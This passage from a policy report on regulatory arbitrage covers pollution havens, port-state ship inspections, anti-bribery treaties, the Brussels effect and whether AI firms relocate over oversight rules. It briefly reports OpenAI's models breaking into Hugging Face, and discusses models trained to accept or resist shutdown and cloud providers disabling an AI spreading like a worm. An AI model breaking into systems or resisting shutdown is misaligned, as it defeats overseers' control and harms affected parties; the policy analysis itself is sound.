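Moving dirty industry abroad also explains little of the improvement in American air quality. Levinson (2009), in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing*, found that most of the fall in factory pollution came from better technology. A shift towards cleaner products accounted for a smaller part, and imports could explain at most about half of this smaller part.

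Recent studies have focused on the European Union's carbon market, which since 2005 has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in the market's first phase and 16% in its second, with no detectable fall in output or employment. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, found no evidence that multinationals had shifted emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014.

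Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, found that the share of carbon-priced products French firms bought from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points. This can be consistent with the more reassuring studies, because a carmaker can keep its factory in France and buy its steel from somewhere else. Those studies also used data that end in 2012 and 2014, when permits were cheap and regulators gave many of them away.

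Pollution can shift between places even if production stays where it is. *Administrative Boundary Reforms and Firm Pollution in China* (2026) finds that when China changed the status of some counties, nitrogen oxide emissions rose in neighbouring counties because firms already there polluted more while producing about as much as before. New arrivals had no measurable effect, so a count of relocations would have missed the increase.

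### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that strict rules don't necessarily put firms at a disadvantage, because well-designed standards lead firms to innovations that can offset part, or more than all, of the cost of complying. They called these savings "innovation offsets".

Porter and van der Linde argued that firms can miss profitable improvements because managers have limited attention and often don't know what waste is costing them. In a government programme to promote efficient lighting, nearly 80% of the projects recovered their cost within two years, yet the firms had not carried them out until they joined the programme.

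Robbins, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for breaking its water discharge permits. A conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its water, which saved more than $115,000 a year. The investment would have paid for itself in about two years even without the rule, and it also improved the quality of the plating.

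Porter and van der Linde also said that regulation "levels the transitional playing field", meaning that it stops a company from gaining an advantage by avoiding environmental investment while its rivals are still learning how to make that investment pay. This part of their argument can be right even if the savings never cover the full cost.

Success stories can't show how often such savings occur. Another of their examples, a dye plant that saved $740,000 a year, later closed. Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995) that such savings were special cases and minuscule relative to the cost of pollution control. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they put American spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and the savings at less than $2 billion, which is under two cents per dollar spent.

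Later researchers split Porter's claim into a weak version, that rules encourage innovation, and a strong version, that the innovation more than pays for the rules. The weak version has reasonable support. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found that industries did more research after their compliance spending rose, but found little evidence of more patents overall. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a later study that found the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon innovation among regulated companies by 30%.

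The strong version, that regulation makes the regulated firms more competitive through innovation, has less support. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found no evidence for it. In the largest plant-level study they reviewed, strict air-quality rules reduced the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8%. But some losses are temporary. Oil refineries around Los Angeles fell behind when local rules tightened, then became more productive than refineries elsewhere in the country.

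*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combines more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for firms and industries, which Cohen and Tubb regard as consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. This pattern would not reassure a firm deciding whether to leave, because a country can gain from a rule that costs the firm money. Mark Beall's claim that controllable AI agents win more customers is close to the strong version, so the evidence on environmental regulation gives it little support.

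### What makes an industry able to move

Ederington, Levinson and Minier asked in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) which industries respond most to higher pollution costs. They used data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992 and considered three obstacles to moving: the cost of shipping the product, the cost of buildings, and the advantages of staying near other firms in the same business.

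A 10% rise in pollution costs increased net imports by about 3.2% in the industries with the lowest obstacles to relocating, and by 0.4% in those with the highest. Of these obstacles, the cost of buildings mattered most. Cement makers, for example, have expensive plants and a heavy product, so they are unlikely to move far from their customers.

Ederington and colleagues found that industries with higher pollution control costs were no more sensitive to an increase in those costs than other industries. This counts against the assumption of many economists that so few firms moved because pollution control cost little, averaging only about 1% of what the industries spent on materials. The dirtiest industries also tend to be the hardest to move.

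A rule's share of total cost is by itself a poor guide to whether a firm will relocate. Suppose a factory costs $100 million a year to run and a new rule adds 1%. Moving saves $1 million a year, so a firm that has to build a $50 million plant abroad needs 50 years to recover the money. If the rule adds 5%, it needs 10 years. If the rule adds 1% but the new plant costs only $5 million, it needs five. An extra $1 million a year in shipping would cancel the 1% saving. Firms A and B also had to compare the cost of moving with the gain, but a real firm has to guess as well whether the difference in rules will last long enough to recover that cost.

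A firm also needs somewhere to move. Ederington and colleagues found that higher American pollution costs increased net imports from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but not from OECD members, where rules were probably similar. American recyclers of used batteries had even fewer options, because an international convention on hazardous waste meant they could in principle export them only to Canada and Mexico. Mexico already had recycling plants, including one that the American manufacturer Johnson Controls had built about five years before the new standard, and both batteries and lead are fairly easy to transport. A company that already has a foreign plant can expand it instead of building a new one. In a study that Dechezleprêtre and Sato review, Hanna found that American multinationals increased their foreign output by 9% when the counties where they operated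 came under strict air-quality rules.

Ederington and colleagues expected the same reasoning to apply to any regulation, but left health and safety rules for others to test. Software resembles the industries that move easily. In their data, publishers had some of the lowest building costs and computer makers some of the lowest shipping costs. An AI company can deliver its product over the internet and rent computers in another country, though its engineers and largest data centres are harder to move. Human review could also add far more than 1% to the cost of an automated service, which would give firms a stronger reason to leave. But unlike the American lead standard, which battery recyclers escaped by moving, an oversight mandate based on where a service is sold would still apply to an AI company that relocated.

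## How have governments stopped firms from escaping a rule by changing jurisdiction?

A shipowner can change jurisdiction far more easily than a battery recycler can. A merchant ship is subject to the safety and labour rules of the country that registers it, known as its flag state, and several countries register ships for owners who have no other connection with them. An owner who finds one country's rules expensive can re-register the ship in a country with laxer rules and keep the same crew, cargo and route.

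Governments inspect ships when they enter port, which has partly stopped shipowners from escaping rules by registering their ships in another country. To limit other kinds of regulatory arbitrage, governments have persuaded competing countries to adopt the same rule, or relied on firms' need to sell in a large market.

### Why a lax flag no longer keeps inspectors away

In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum and agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. The memorandum now has 28 members, including Canada and Russia, although Russia has been suspended since 2022.

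The inspectors enforce international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. A country cannot exempt ships that fly its flag by refusing to join a convention, because the memorandum allows such ships "no more favourable treatment", according to the text reprinted by ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute.

Inspectors concentrate on the ships most likely to be dangerous. The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026) explains that each ship has a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, operator, certifying organisation and recent record. A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. If inspectors find a clear hazard, they detain the ship until the owner fixes it.

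A ship that is repeatedly detained is banned from every member's ports, for at least three months the first time, 12 months the second and 24 months the third. After that the ban can become permanent. Changing the ship's flag or owner does not lift a ban, so reflagging lets an owner escape a flag state's rules but not the port's.

Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, detained ships 688 times (4.18%) and issued 19 bans, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report places flags on white, grey and black lists based on their detentions over three years. The ten flags on the black list accounted for about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions from 2023 to 2025. Inspectors detained Cameroon-flagged ships in 32% of inspections and Norway-flagged ships in 1.3%.

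Detention alone may not deter a careless owner. Suppose an owner saves $300,000 a year by neglecting a ship that earns $20,000 a day. Inspectors visit twice a year and detain the ship for ten days after one inspection in six, roughly the average rate for black-listed flags. The owner can expect to lose 2 × 1/6 × $200,000, or about $67,000 a year, in earnings, so neglect is still profitable. But the owner has to make repairs before the ship can leave, which uses up part of the saving, and a three-month ban could cost another $1.8 million if the owner can't find the ship work elsewhere.

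The lists also give flag states a reason to compete on quality. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit, so ships lose time in port if their registry has a bad record. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the best-known registries for foreign owners, accounted for more than a third of inspections from 2023 to 2025, and all three flags were on the white list. They are no longer a good example of lax flags, though the lists can't show how much of the improvement came from port inspections.

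### Do the inspections make ships safer?

In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff examined 874 repeat inspections in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that reported deficiencies fell by 63% after a ship's previous inspection. Some of those ships would probably have improved anyway, because inspectors tend to choose ships in unusually bad condition and owners eventually repair them. Deficiencies are also only an indirect measure of danger.

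Accidents are a better measure. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, measured an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious accidents, but could not measure one for lesser accidents. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, combined insurance values with more than half a million ship arrivals. They estimated that inspections save $70,000 to $190,000 on average, depending on ship type, but only $20,000 to $45,000 at the median. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a minority of ships, especially older and larger ones.

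Knapp has since told the shipping news outlet TradeWinds that flags are "not an important factor" in predicting future incidents. A ship's size, age and how long its owner has been in business are more useful predictors. One would expect this if careless owners can register under respectable flags, and it suggests that regulators should pay more attention to who controls a ship than to where it is registered.

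The detention rate in 2025 was well above the 2.99% recorded in 2019, and the Paris MoU could not trace the rise to any particular kind of fault. It also warns of substandard ships that pass through members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, and of ships that fly false flags or carry fraudulent certificates. Owners who don't need European ports can ignore the threat of being banned from them.

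Port inspections in other regions make avoidance harder. Asia-Pacific authorities carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, their highest number ever, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Inspectors in Europe and the Asia-Pacific can work from much the same conventions, so a shipowner faces similar safety rules in Rotterdam and Yokohama. AI has no comparable set of conventions, and most AI services never pass through a place where an inspector could stop them.

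### An autonomous ship still needs a human master

Shipping regulators have also started to write rules for human oversight. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers cargo ships that can operate partly or wholly without people controlling them.

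Under the code, every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on board if other people are. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be in charge at a time. The crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it and override it, and they should have enough time and information to understand the situation before they take over.

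This supervision duty includes a form of shutdown duty. A ship in mid-ocean can't simply switch off, so it must have a "fallback state", a predefined condition it enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. The fallback must avoid harm to people, other ships and the sea. Under the code, it is part of the design, and the company is expected to test it.

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a named master is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time or authority to control it, making the oversight token. The code's chapter on manning sets no maximum number of ships per master, so companies may be tempted to assign too many ships to one person, as they might assign too many drones to one coordinator. Leite Neves da Luz wants regulators to study near misses and failed attempts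 to override a ship, as well as count voyages without accidents.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the target for adopting a binding version, which would enter into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought that unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*.

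Until the code becomes mandatory, flag states decide when a ship needs it and whether the ship's arrangements are good enough, so an owner could look for a flag with an undemanding approval process. Port inspectors can enforce only conventions that are in force, so they probably could not detain a ship just for falling short of a voluntary code. Existing conventions still apply to autonomous ships, which limits how lenient a flag state can be.

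### Foreign bribery, before and after rivals were bound

Port inspection works when the firm has to bring something into the country. Bribery abroad is harder to control because the payment, the official and the contract may all be in another country. In the 1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to making questionable or illegal payments. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business.

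The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act barred American companies from bribing foreign officials, while most of their foreign rivals remained free to do so. Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. When the General Accounting Office surveyed large American companies in 1981, more than 30% of those that did business abroad said they had lost overseas business because of the law.

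Researchers disagreed about whether these complaints were justified. John Graham (1984) compared American exports to countries where bribery was common with exports to other countries and found no sign that the law had hurt them. James Hines's *Forbidden Payment* (1995) looked at more kinds of business, including investment, joint ventures and aircraft sales, and found that American activity in bribery-prone countries fell sharply after 1977. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American firms without doing much to reduce bribery, as one would expect if rivals took over the contracts and kept paying bribes.

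Congress tried to extend the U.S. ban on foreign bribery to American firms' foreign competitors instead of repealing it. In 1988 it asked the president to seek an agreement with other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 33 countries signed the resulting convention in December 1997. Each party must make foreign bribery a crime, and the parties review one another's laws and enforcement.

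Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra (2008), in *The effectiveness of laws against bribery abroad*, found that investors from countries that had implemented the convention reduced their investment in corrupt countries. American investors did so only after the convention was in place, although their own law was already two decades old. This is hard to reconcile with Hines's finding that they retreated early. But the two studies cover different periods, and the United States brought few cases in the 1980s and 1990s, so some companies may have returned once they saw how weak enforcement was.

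Less investment does not prove less bribery, so Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018) tried to measure bribery itself among foreign companies in Vietnam. They gave some managers a list of harmless activities and others the same list with bribery added, then asked only how many of the activities the company had done, so that no manager had to admit to bribery. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20% of companies have paid bribes. Companies from countries that had signed the OECD's anti-bribery convention bribed less only after the OECD began a tougher round of reviews.

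A follow-up with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford, *Leakage in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021), found that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more after the same change, so some of the bribery had moved to competitors the rule did not reach. The study covers only Vietnam, but it is unusually direct evidence that a common rule can level the playing field among its members and still leave them at a disadvantage to outsiders. China, for example, never joined the convention, though it has its own law against foreign bribery.

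Enforcement is also uneven among members. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. In February 2025, after nearly three decades of common rules, President Trump paused American enforcement, repeating the 1977 complaint that it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement four months later with narrower priorities.

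### Can the European market set the rule for everyone?

A large market may be able to spread its rules without a treaty. Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because companies often follow EU rules worldwide even though the law requires it only in Europe. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out five conditions for it, and an AI oversight duty meets some of them better than others.

- **Market size.** Companies must value the market too much to leave it. The EU has about 450 million mostly affluent consumers, so most global AI companies would probably pay for a stop control to reach them. A Chinese company that sells only in China would not.
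- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU needs the expertise and power to enforce its rules. It can impose large fines, but judging whether a reviewer really influences decisions is difficult, and late preparations by national authorities helped to delay the high-risk duties.
- **Strict rules.** The EU must prefer stricter standards than other places do, because companies design for the strictest important market. Article 14 goes further than any American federal law on AI. California could still set the stricter standard for shutdown controls if it legislates soon.
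- **Inelastic targets.** The regulated activity must be hard to move. Consumers seldom emigrate to avoid a product rule, whereas investors can easily send their money elsewhere. Rules for companies that sell AI in Europe meet this condition. Rules for companies that use AI meet it less well, though Article 2 of the AI Act also covers some output from systems operated abroad.
- **Non-divisibility.** It must be cheaper or more convenient to follow one standard everywhere than to run separate versions.

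Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied and extended this theory in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before the AI Act became law. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would change products outside Europe, particularly high-risk systems from large American technology companies. They also thought other governments were likely to copy parts of it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, but Korea may have had its own reasons for that.

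Their analysis of divisibility is the most useful part for an oversight duty. A company that wants separate versions of a product has to split them at some point in development. If the rule affects the training data or the training, the split comes early and the company has to repeat expensive work. If the rule affects only a setting or a screen, the split comes late and costs little.

If a firm trained a model to accept shutdown without resisting only for the European market, it would need a separate model for other markets from the training stage onward. A second model that resists shutdown would be expensive to train, and few customers would want it. So if the European market is worth serving, this part of oversight should spread to other markets along with the stop button.

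A company can use the same AI system everywhere and add human review late in the process only where it is required, which can save a lot of money. Suppose a company's system makes 100 million decisions a year, a quarter of them in the EU, and each review costs the 53 cents assumed for the two lenders. Reviewing every decision would cost €53 million a year, while reviewing only the EU decisions would cost €13 million. The company could therefore save €40 million a year by treating customers differently according to where they live. Even if maintaining two procedures cost €5 million, the company would still save money.

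The same applies to an AI agent that asks permission before it sends a payment or deletes a file. Turning off that request outside Europe takes a one-line change to a settings file, and customers may prefer the faster version. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to spread oversight controls much further than their actual use. That would still help, since a hospital in Brazil could choose to use the controls, but competitors outside Europe would face no pressure to pay for reviewers.

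Firms have responded to earlier EU rules both by applying them worldwide and by avoiding them. Apple moved its iPhones to the USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, more than a year before the EU's deadline, because making two versions of the phone would have been wasteful. When the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers everywhere. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company. This put them beyond the regulation's reach, so they could no longer rely on European law to enforce the similar privacy controls that Facebook promised everyone.

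### Certifying countries instead of companies

If more countries required human oversight of AI, companies would have less room to review decisions only in Europe. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes spreading shared rules through an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. It would certify countries, which would license and inspect their own companies.

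Certified countries would then refuse to import goods made partly with AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to such countries. A government that tried to attract AI companies with lax rules would put its other exporters at risk, so governments would have a reason not to do this. The lists of flags work similarly, because one careless shipowner can harm the standing of everyone who uses the same registry.

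Aviation offers some evidence that a government can get another country to improve its regulation by limiting access to its own market. The FAA rates foreign aviation regulators and does not let airlines from a country with a failing regulator add routes to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market until Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

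The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The threat of listing is less credible against powerful countries. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on either its grey list or its black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

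For AI, governments would first have to agree on what counts as adequate human oversight. They would also need auditors who could tell a working regulator from one that only publishes rules, and major economies would have to be willing to block one another's trade. Nobody has tested whether customs officials could enforce the import ban. An aircraft can be identified by its registration number, but a car designed with the help of an uncertified AI system looks like any other car. Excluded countries might also challenge the ban under trade law.

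The hardest case is a country that develops advanced AI and refuses to join the certification system. If the United States or China refused, the other members might lose more from the ban than the excluded country did, and they would be tempted to make exceptions. The system could probably discipline small jurisdictions that offer themselves as havens, but it is less likely to control the countries where most advanced AI is developed.

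### Making cloud companies check their customers

AI developers may be able to move to another country, but they still need enormous numbers of chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose using the companies that supply this computing power as intermediaries between governments and developers. Brokers already do something similar when they check their customers' orders.

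Under one proposal, a compute provider would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. The last role would give a third party a duty to shut systems down. If an AI system began spreading like a computer worm and its developer could not or would not stop it, the provider could disable the machines running it.

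Compute providers can probably already tell from billing records and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing power the work has used. But without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot currently check which data it trains on or whether it has tested the model for dangerous abilities. They would be even less able to tell whether somebody in the customer's office reads an AI system's recommendations before approving them. Compute providers could therefore help to enforce a shutdown duty but would be of little use in enforcing a supervision duty.

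They would also miss many of the systems that the AI Act covers. Heim and colleagues focus on work that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but software that ranks job applicants may run on a few ordinary servers. The approach fits the American proposals better, which apply mainly to the most expensive models.

Several leading AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. The provider would then be checking itself or a business partner, and could lose a lot of money by cutting the customer off. The SEC refused to let trading customers control their own limits for much the same reason. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's internal use of its own computers, but a regulator would then have to inspect the provider instead of relying on it.

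A customer could also rent from a provider in a country without such duties. Heim and colleagues say the scheme depends on adoption by many countries and acknowledge that it might make American providers less attractive to foreign customers. American companies made a similar complaint about the bribery law. Few suppliers can host the largest models, so an agreement covering them should be easier to reach than one covering every AI company. But a government that wants to attract data centres would have a reason to stay out.

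In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rules. No government has yet shown that a cloud company can reliably recognise a prohibited AI system among its customers' work, or that it would cut off a major customer when told to.

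## Have AI companies moved or withheld products because of regulation?

No leading AI developer appears to have moved its headquarters to escape an AI safety law, though AI companies have often warned that strict laws would drive them away. Several leading developers have launched products late in Europe or withheld them there, mostly because of data protection law.

### Threats to leave, and what followed

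In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the company might withdraw ChatGPT from the EU over the draft AI Act. Two days later he wrote that it had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). OpenAI later opened European offices, including one in Paris described in OpenAI's *Pioneering AI in Europe* (2025). It is now helping to train 20,000 small and medium-sized European businesses in AI, according to OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026).

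That doesn't prove Altman was bluffing, because the law changed. He had objected that OpenAI's general-purpose models might count as high-risk. OpenAI lobbied against this, as TIME reported the following month, and the final Act treats such systems as high-risk only when they are put to a high-risk use. OpenAI never had to decide whether to stay in the EU under the rule Altman had complained about.

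California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill with a shutdown duty, drew similar warnings. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI did not say that it would itself leave the state.

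In the exchange covered in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that leaving made no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. This answers the warning about incorporating elsewhere but not the one about withholding models, though a company that withheld its models would have given up a market of 39 million people. Neither warning was tested, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

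Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, said that summer that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but his stated reason was a California law on gender identity in schools, not AI regulation. A month later he supported SB 1047.

### Did AI companies leave California after SB 53?

OpenAI also opposed SB 53, the milder law that took effect in January 2026, and it stayed in California, though it had promised to do so. Its leaders had discussed leaving if the state obstructed its planned restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, but a spokesperson denied any concrete plan to move.

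OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties, and to give 21 days' notice before moving. In return, the Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's continued presence in California is therefore weak evidence about how burdensome SB 53 is.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The month before, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule. The company was already rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in, so it would gain if its rivals had to pay for similar monitoring. Either that advantage or the need to repair its reputation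 could explain the request.

Office leases are stronger evidence than letters. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed a 13-year lease in San Francisco and will move in during 2027. Anthropic's total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports that AI companies' demand for American offices rose 85% in a year and that a single San Francisco district accounts for a quarter of it.

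These figures rule out an exodus but not a smaller effect. The office data come from VTS, which sells software to landlords, and measure the space companies are looking for rather than the space they have rented. The figures also don't show how demand would have grown without SB 53. If the city's AI demand would have doubled without the law and grew by 85% with it, the law would have driven some business away during a boom. SB 53 also gives companies little reason to move, because it is a disclosure law and applies wherever a developer has its headquarters.

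Studies of older rules are better designed. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Investment in EU start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones, especially for young firms and those that relied on data. This shows that investors responded to the rule, but not that founders moved abroad, and the study covers only the short run. No comparable study of an AI oversight law appears to exist.

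### Which products reached Europe late?

The largest dataset on delayed launches comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to their US launches. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of language support.

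Data protection was the main legal obstacle, particularly rules on training models with personal data. Britain kept much the same data protection law when it left the EU, so the gap between 11% and 7%, or about 15 releases, is probably due more to how regulators apply the law than to its wording. GovAI cites the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

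Some delays affected only one way of using a model. Anthropic's web app offered Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, to European users 71 days late, but developers could build on it from the start. A company in Berlin could therefore sell a service based on Claude before Anthropic's app was available there.

GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, often the companies' own explanations, which may be self-serving. The dataset also leaves out products built on models, such as search features and agents. The following table lists prominent delays, mostly of products. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* and Euronews (2025) describe several of them.

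| Product | US launch | Delay in the EU | Legal reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | Almost 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | About 18 months | Data protection |
| Google AI Overviews | May 2024 | 9 to 10 months | Regulation in general |
| ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | About a month | AI Act, according to commentators |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
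| OpenAI Sora | December 2024 | Under 3 months | None |
| OpenAI Operator | January 2025 | At least 4 weeks | None |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | Withheld from EU developers | Data protection, in Meta's earlier explanation for similar models |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | No date given at launch | None |

Of the nine cases, three trace to data protection, one to the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for the largest platforms), and none to a duty of human oversight. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta AI was delayed partly because the Irish regulator questioned Meta's use of adults' Facebook and Instagram data for training. Google complained about the regulatory burden as a whole.

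The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links OpenAI's delay in releasing its voice feature in the EU to the AI Act. CEPA, a think tank, explains that the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and that it was unclear how the ban affected a voice assistant that can recognise emotions in speech. OpenAI released the feature in the EU in October 2024, before the ban took effect, so uncertainty delayed it by a few weeks at most.

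In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it with new privacy controls. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) treats the ban as a matter of privacy law.

Some European officials consider short delays acceptable. Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, told CEPA that a product might arrive up to half a year later than elsewhere, but "we want to be sure" that it does people good. Small businesses may notice the delays. In a survey by ACT | The App Association, six in ten small technology firms in the EU and Britain said they faced delayed access to advanced models. That is compatible with GovAI's 11%, because one popular model can affect thousands of firms. But the firms reported their own losses, and the association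 gets much of its funding from Apple, which is in a dispute with the EU over the Digital Markets Act.

Delays have become rarer. GovAI found no delays in the EU or Britain for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. American export controls led to that year's most prominent withdrawal, that of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

### Why did AI agents arrive late?

Agents are the products most likely to raise questions of human oversight. When OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that fills in forms and orders groceries on websites, Altman said Europe would "take a while" but did not explain why, according to Davies (2025). Four weeks later OpenAI extended it to Britain, Japan and several other countries but left out the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

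No single law explains that list of countries well. Switzerland is not bound by the AI Act, so the Act cannot directly explain why OpenAI left it out. Britain has nearly the same data protection law as the EU, yet it got Operator early. OpenAI may have treated the EU and its neighbours as one region for legal checks. OpenAI says its more recent Computer History feature also reached Britain late, so the grouping changes from product to product.

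Operator was already fairly easy to oversee. When it eventually arrived in Europe, ActuIA reported that users could take control at any time and that the agent could ask for a person's help with sensitive steps such as changing a password. The lack of an override is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator's main functions, launched on 17 July 2025 and also kept the user in control, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The Decoder reported that European access was still in preparation that day, and OpenAI again did not name a law.

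### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

A company can also stay in the EU and look for a more lenient regulator. Under the GDPR, it deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European establishment. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for Europeans' data in February 2024, less than a year after the Italian ban. OpenAI appears to have been choosing its regulator, though Dublin's low corporate taxes and the many American technology companies with European bases there could also explain the move. The Irish regulator was not reliably lenient either, since its questions delayed both Bard and Meta AI.

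The AI Act gives companies less room to choose their supervisor. It follows the EU's product safety law, under which any member state's authorities can act against a product sold in that state. According to Cooley, the 2026 amending law also gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except in areas such as policing and finance. The largest developers therefore can't choose between Irish and Italian supervisors, for example, for most of their own AI products.

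The EU AI Act requires each member state to provide at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision, so firms will have more sandboxes to choose from. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which developers pick the country with the easiest scheme. Governments have a reason to compete because a popular sandbox can attract AI businesses.

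Ahern's own account of the rules suggests that companies would gain less from a lax sandbox than they might expect. A participant that follows its plan in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act, but other laws still apply, and people it harms can sue. It receives a report that may speed up later checks, but no certificate of compliance. It may also have to disclose trade secrets to officials who deal with its competitors. Large companies with good lawyers may decide not to take part.

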